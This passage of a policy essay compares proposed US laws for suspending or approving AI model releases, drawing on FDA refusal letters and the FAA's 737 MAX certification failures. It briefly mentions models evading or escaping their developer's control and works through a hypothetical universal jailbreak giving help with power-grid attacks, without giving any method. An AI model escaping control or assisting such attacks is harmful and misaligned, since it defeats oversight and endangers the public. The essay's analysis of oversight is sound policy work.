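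The FDA kept this promise for about seven months. In April 2026, a law firm petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed drug company, complaining that some published letters still contained confidential details. The FDA stopped publishing new letters that month but did not confirm the pause until July (Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*). Days after confirming it, the agency posted 14 more letters (Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*). On 12 November, Liu reported signs of another halt (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

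The FDA nevertheless published its next prominent refusal within days. It rejected a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics on 13 November (Hobbs 2026, *Watchdog Wednesday*). Summit announced the decision that Sunday, and the FDA released its rejection letter two days later. According to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection letter reveals FDA's deeper concerns about trial design, safety*, the FDA wrote that it could not tell how well the drug would work in Americans because 93% of the events behind the main result had occurred in patients enrolled in China. The agency had warned Summit about this in 2023 and 2025. It recommended a new trial in several regions and stated what the trial would have to show.

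Anthropic received much less in June, when the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 contained neither evidence nor conditions for lifting the order. A rule requiring officials to publish their refusals would have achieved little in that case, because the letter contained no explanation. For such a rule to be useful, officials first have to write down their reasons and what would satisfy them.

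Publishing refusal letters seems to have changed how drug companies behave. Disc Medicine released its own letter in February 2026 when it announced the refusal, and financial analysts say that companies now give more detail (BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*). One of them, Ritu Baral of TD Cowen, added that she had not seen the effect formally measured. Repeating Lurie's comparison with recent letters would measure it. The FDA was still citing Lurie's old study in October 2026 (*Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger*, 2026).

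Other drug companies can learn from the letters too. By mid-2026 the collection held nearly 350, and analysts at the bank Jefferies found that more than half of the refusals involved manufacturing problems, according to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*. An AI developer that knew why the government had delayed a competitor's model could fix the same weakness in its own model before submitting it.

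The FDA's legal trouble with publishing its rejection letters could also arise with decisions about AI. FDA regulations treat the existence of an application as confidential unless the company has announced it. BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* quotes Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, as saying that publishing some of the letters is therefore "just not legal". The FDA has proposed a new rule and asked Congress for explicit authority. Congress could avoid this uncertainty for AI reviews by writing a publication requirement into the AI bills now before it.

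Regulators can also get the facts wrong. When the FDA rejected a muscular dystrophy treatment from Capricor Therapeutics in November 2026, it announced that it had sent the company a further letter about problems with its trial data and that Capricor would have a chance to respond. Capricor's chief executive said no such letter had arrived and that the FDA had admitted the mistake (BioSpace's *Capricor CEO vows to ‘keep going’ after second rejection*). The petition that led to the pause in April asked the FDA to warn companies before publishing a letter and give them ten days to object. Such a warning would have helped here. Ten days is also short enough for AI, provided the period starts after the decision and doesn't delay it.

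Redaction would be harder for AI in one respect, because a criminal could use a published jailbreak the same day, whereas a careless redaction in a drug document gives a rival company a commercial advantage. But the US government reviews only a handful of AI models a year, so the staff shortage that deterred Gottlieb should matter less.

### The software change that parts of the aviation regulator missed

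The refusal letters at least recorded what the FDA knew. On the 737 MAX, parts of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made decisions without knowing how the aircraft had changed.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which altered its handling. To compensate, it added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only when it received signals of both a steep angle to the airflow and a strong turning force. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the tail by about 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing also removed the force condition, so one faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS.

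News of the change spread unevenly. The table combines findings from the Transportation Department inspector general's 2020 timeline of the approval with facts that Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department.

| Group | What it knew about the stronger MCAS before the first crash |
|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers and test pilots | They designed and flew it |
| FAA flight test staff | They learned of it during test flights |
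| Key FAA certification engineers | They told the inspector general that they had not known |
| The FAA group that sets pilot training | It believed that MCAS still worked only at high speed |
| Airline pilots | Most had never heard of MCAS |

The training group's ignorance had the clearest consequences. At the end of March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed, on the understanding that pilots would almost never encounter the system. In July 2017 it published its final report on training, which did not mention MCAS and let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the new one after a computer course. Boeing had a strong reason to want this result because, according to the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount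 of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

Boeing admitted in the settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change either. If they were right, communication had already failed inside Boeing.

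The FAA's engineers also worked from outdated information. In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened, found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents after MCAS changed. Boeing had described different parts of the system to separate groups at the FAA, which made it hard for anyone there to understand the whole system. The FAA had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The House committee found that some of them knew of safety problems and did not report them to the FAA.

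In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. A similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 in March 2019. Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a repair the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The public learned of the estimate only at a congressional hearing in December 2019. More disclosure by Boeing might have prevented the first crash, but the FAA already had a good idea of the danger before the second.

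The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information in writing. For any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, this includes how the system works and how it might fail. Manufacturers must update the FAA when they change the design or learn something new. The manuals must describe such systems and explain what to do if they malfunction. The Act also protects employees who do approval work for the FAA from interference by their managers.

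AI developers change their products between testing and release far more often, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. A duty to report every change in writing would overwhelm reviewers with notices about trivial adjustments. A more practical rule would require notice only when a change could alter a conclusion a reviewer has already reached. The EU code comes close to this. A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially weakened, for example because the model's abilities have changed. The update goes to the AI Office, but outside evaluators have no right to a copy.

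The notice also has to reach everyone who relied on the old information. Several American agencies take part in reviewing a new model, and a developer could tell one of them about a late change while another still bases its advice on the earlier version. Something similar happened with the FAA's flight test staff and training group, even though both were part of the same agency.

Mistakes are easier to reverse with most AI models than with aircraft. The 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months, while Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every user within hours and installed a new filter in less than three weeks. A short review is therefore less dangerous for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, as long as someone watches for problems after release. This does not apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall every copy the way aviation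 authorities could ground every 737 MAX.

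## Proposed laws on approvals, refusals and appeals

No American statute names who decides whether an AI model can be released or sets a standard for that decision, as statutes do for FDA and FAA decisions. In August 2026 senators asked the Trump administration which officials made such decisions about AI models and under what legal powers, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). Several bills in Congress would give the government a formal power to stop a model, but their procedures differ widely.

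### What a procedure has to settle

A law on release decisions should name one official to make them. OpenAI had already satisfied two White House offices about GPT-5.6 when the commerce secretary called with further demands. The law also needs a standard that developers can apply to their own models before submitting them, and a deadline for the decision. It must state what happens if the deadline passes without one.

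Officials should have to give written reasons for a refusal and describe what would change their decision, or the developer will have little to appeal against. The law must also settle who may appeal. The developer is the obvious candidate, but customers also lose when a model becomes unavailable, as Legion LegalTech did with Fable 5. People whom a model might harm have an interest in challenging its approval. The law should also specify what officials publish and when.

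### If the deadline passes without a decision

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would let a developer release a powerful model if the government missed its review deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible extension of 30 more. If the review finished on time, release would generally depend on the developer following the NSA's recommendations.

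This protects developers from indefinite delay and gives the government a reason to hire enough reviewers. But a developer could answer questions slowly until the deadline passed, unless the law paused the countdown until it replied. An official with doubts but no proof could also let the deadline pass to avoid responsibility for approving or refusing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a similar rule in a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations, pointing out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

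Some proposed laws would keep a model off the market until officials approve it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, according to Hashim and colleagues. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before a powerful model could go on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

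A developer that needs approval has a strong incentive to hand over complete information early. Officials have less reason to hurry, and they can block a model by delaying the decision instead of formally refusing it. Delay hurts a small company with one product more than a large one that can keep selling its older models.

Suppose developers submit six models a month and the office can review four. If a missed deadline allows release, two unreviewed models go on sale every month, though officials can choose to review the four that worry them most. If a missed deadline bars release, no unreviewed model goes on sale, but after six months twelve are waiting and a new one waits three months for its turn.

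It would make sense for the rule to depend on how dangerous the model is. If officials miss the deadline, the law could allow the release of most models but bar those that the developer's own tests show to be unusually dangerous. The developer of a barred model should be able to ask a judge to order a decision. In either case, officials should announce that the deadline passed without a decision, so that customers don't mistake an expired review for an approval.

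### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The most detailed procedure is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July. Developers would not need approval to release a model, but the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict one that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute in one of several ways, such as helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control.

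The secretary's first order would be provisional. Before issuing it, the secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent. The order would have to describe the source of the risk, any repair that would remove it, and the conditions for lifting the order. Commerce's letter about Fable 5 contained no such conditions.

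The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and demonstrate that adequate evidence supported it.

A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that came sooner. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings of fact. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The secretary would publish final orders with redactions, but would have to send provisional ones only to the developer and committees of Congress.

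Delay by the secretary would mostly help the developer. If the secretary never ruled on a hearing request, no final order could follow and the provisional order would lapse. However, the bill provides no consequence if the secretary misses the 14-day deadline to answer a developer that has repaired its model and applied to have the order lifted.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ignore an order issued any other way and sue to have it declared invalid. The bill might not have prevented the June order against Anthropic. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a future secretary could cite the same risk to argue that the procedure did not apply.

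### How the other bills compare

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The threshold for deaths, injuries and damage is the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold, since the law would apply to its models.

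According to Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a temporary slowdown or a shutdown.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have published only an outline. They promise "targeted emergency authority" and due process for developers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

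The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act and summaries of the other bills. "Not given" means only that the summary does not cover the point.

| Bill | Who decides | Standard for stopping a model | Deadline, and result if officials miss it | Reasons, appeals and publication | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | No approval needed; orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | Written reasons; hearing, then court; final orders published | In committee; Trahan is revising it |
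| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Not given | Approval needed, so a missed deadline would presumably bar release | Not given | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not given | Due process promised, without details | Outline published on 19 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | Threat of catastrophic harm | Model presumably stays on sale without an order | Not given | Introduced in the House |
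| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, from listed causes | Model stays on sale until the judge rules | Judge decides; rest not given | Private draft |
| American AI Security Act | NSA reviews, under Commerce's rules | Serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | 30 days, possibly 60; a missed deadline allows release | Not given | In committee |

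None of these proposals is law. Schiff's bill is only days old, according to Targeted News Service. In September he had called for independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Senate negotiators were also working that month on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

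The FRONTIER Act's procedure may change. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force, but ten days later Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text had not appeared (*Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

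Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 more senators to override the veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain.

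### The constitutional case for safeguards

American courts distrust "prior restraint", in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Requiring a licence to release a model might count as prior restraint if the model or its answers are speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights. They still expect courts to accept an approval system, because its procedures can protect developers who feel wronged.

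The courts worked out what such procedures need in cases about older kinds of licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system in which a state board had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any ban before a judge rules must be short, and that the judge must decide promptly. Courts also insist on clear standards, because an official with unlimited discretion can refuse someone a licence for their opinions without admitting why.

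Anthropic's draft most closely resembles the *Freedman* model, since the government would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. The FRONTIER Act would put the burden of proof on the secretary at the hearing, but in court the developer would have to show that the final order was arbitrary or unlawful. The Supreme Court has accepted something similar for some business licences. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the leading opinion allowed a city to leave the applicant to sue, but still required a decision within a set time and prompt access to a judge.

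The FRONTIER Act's weakest point under this test is that no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A model could therefore be off the market for 45 days before a judge considered the evidence, compared with the about 19 days that Fable 5 was offline.

It is far from certain that courts would apply these rules to AI models. Mark and Scher describe the case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed an export licence to publish his encryption program. A federal judge agreed in 1996 that software could be speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court, and the question is still open.

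Other constitutional requirements would apply even if models are not speech. Mark and Scher see little risk of a due process challenge, but advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that loses an approval has a stronger complaint than one that never had it. Mark and Scher also argue that courts would require Congress to pass a new law before agencies could license models.

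### A jailbreak two days after release

Suppose a large company releases a model called Kestrel, and two days later a researcher finds a universal jailbreak and reports it to the company. The jailbreak lets anyone get expert help from Kestrel with attacks on power grids, though nobody has yet used it to do harm. The table shows how the case would proceed under the July text of the FRONTIER Act and under Anthropic's draft. It assumes that an outside evaluator already reviews the company, as both proposals would require.

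| Days after release | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The company learns of the jailbreak but need not report it to Commerce as an incident | The company learns of the jailbreak; it must report only "major safety incidents" |
| 4 | The evaluator concludes that catastrophe is an imminent risk | The evaluator reaches the same conclusion |
| 7 | Last day for the evaluator to tell the commerce secretary | Last day for the evaluator to tell the Commerce Department |
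| 8 | The secretary sends the company a provisional order, and Kestrel goes offline | Commerce asks a judge to halt Kestrel, which stays on sale |
| 10 | The company requests a hearing | The company can answer Commerce's evidence in court |
| 11 | Last day for the secretary to tell Congress | The judge may still be considering the case |
| 20 | The company finishes a repair and applies to have the order lifted | The company can tell the judge about the repair |
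| 34 | The secretary's answer on the repair is due | No date given |
| 40 | The hearing decision is due | No date given |
| 47 | Kestrel can return unless the secretary has issued a final order | Kestrel is offline only if the judge has ordered it |

The FRONTIER Act would get a dangerous model offline sooner, but a mistaken order would also take effect immediately. Anthropic's draft would let the company contest the evidence while the model was still on sale. The delay could be short, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. But a judge who knows little about AI might hesitate to shut down a major product on the government's word.

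The public would probably learn more under Anthropic's draft, because court filings are normally public unless a judge seals them. Under the FRONTIER Act, users would notice on day 8 that Kestrel was no longer available, but the secretary would not have to publish the reasons unless the order became final.

Both procedures depend on the evaluator hearing about the jailbreak and taking it seriously. If the company considered it minor and told nobody, Commerce might never find out, or might find out by telephone, as officials did about Fable 5. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. An evaluator who decides that new information has invalidated an earlier favourable assessment must tell Commerce and the company within seven days, even if no catastrophe is imminent. Congress could go further by adding serious jailbreaks to the incidents that developers must report within 72 hours.

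Either bill would make it much harder to act on a jailbreak like the one Amazon found. The FRONTIER Act excludes information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic therefore could not have used that exclusion by showing that GPT-5.5 found the same weaknesses. It could still have argued that help anyone can get from a competitor's chatbot is "publicly available" and so falls outside another part of the definition.

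### Objections to a formal procedure

Mark and Scher themselves worry that administrative procedure is too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write its first rules and most large developers at least a year to comply. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. By comparison, OpenAI released four major models in eight months of 2026. Settling definitions can take even longer. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

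But most of this delay comes from writing general rules. A decision about one model can be quick if Congress puts the main definitions and deadlines in the statute and lets officials update the technical tests. Not all developers object to a wait of some weeks. On 30 November Dario Amodei suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop better ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

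Publishing the reasons for an order could also tell criminals how to misuse a model. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions for public safety and national security, but the secretary must describe and justify them. Congress can receive the sensitive details in a classified annex. Protecting these details would be harder at the hearing, because the bill entitles the developer to all the information the secretary relied on and makes no exception for classified evidence. The government would probably ask for an exception. A sensible compromise would be to show classified evidence to company lawyers or engineers with security clearances, so that the developer can check whether it is right.

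A more serious worry is that an administration could use the power against a company it dislikes. Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless" and noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated it. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment before it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Days before the letter, Amodei had proposed letting the government block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

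Written findings would make favouritism easier to detect, because a court or a congressional committee could ask why a competitor's similar model had not received an order. The FRONTIER Act would give only partial protection, because the secretary would choose the hearing officer and decide the outcome, and even an order that later lapsed could ruin a product launch. An independent hearing officer and a judge's review within a week or two would reduce that risk. Without a new law, a hostile administration could still use export controls, which have fewer safeguards.

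Some advocates of regulation instead fear that a weak procedure will reassure the public without making models safer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that transparency would not be enough without binding government standards, and that audits must be compulsory and independent. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the related criticism that the FRONTIER Act would give the government a great deal of information but let it act only on very large dangers. For example, a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but the secretary could suspend the model only if a catastrophe was imminent.

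The July text supports this criticism. If an evaluator concluded that a company's protections were inadequate, the company would have to reply within 14 days, but it could keep the model on sale without making the recommended fixes. It would also have to publish the evaluator's report, with redactions, within 30 days, so customers could learn that the evaluator had objected.
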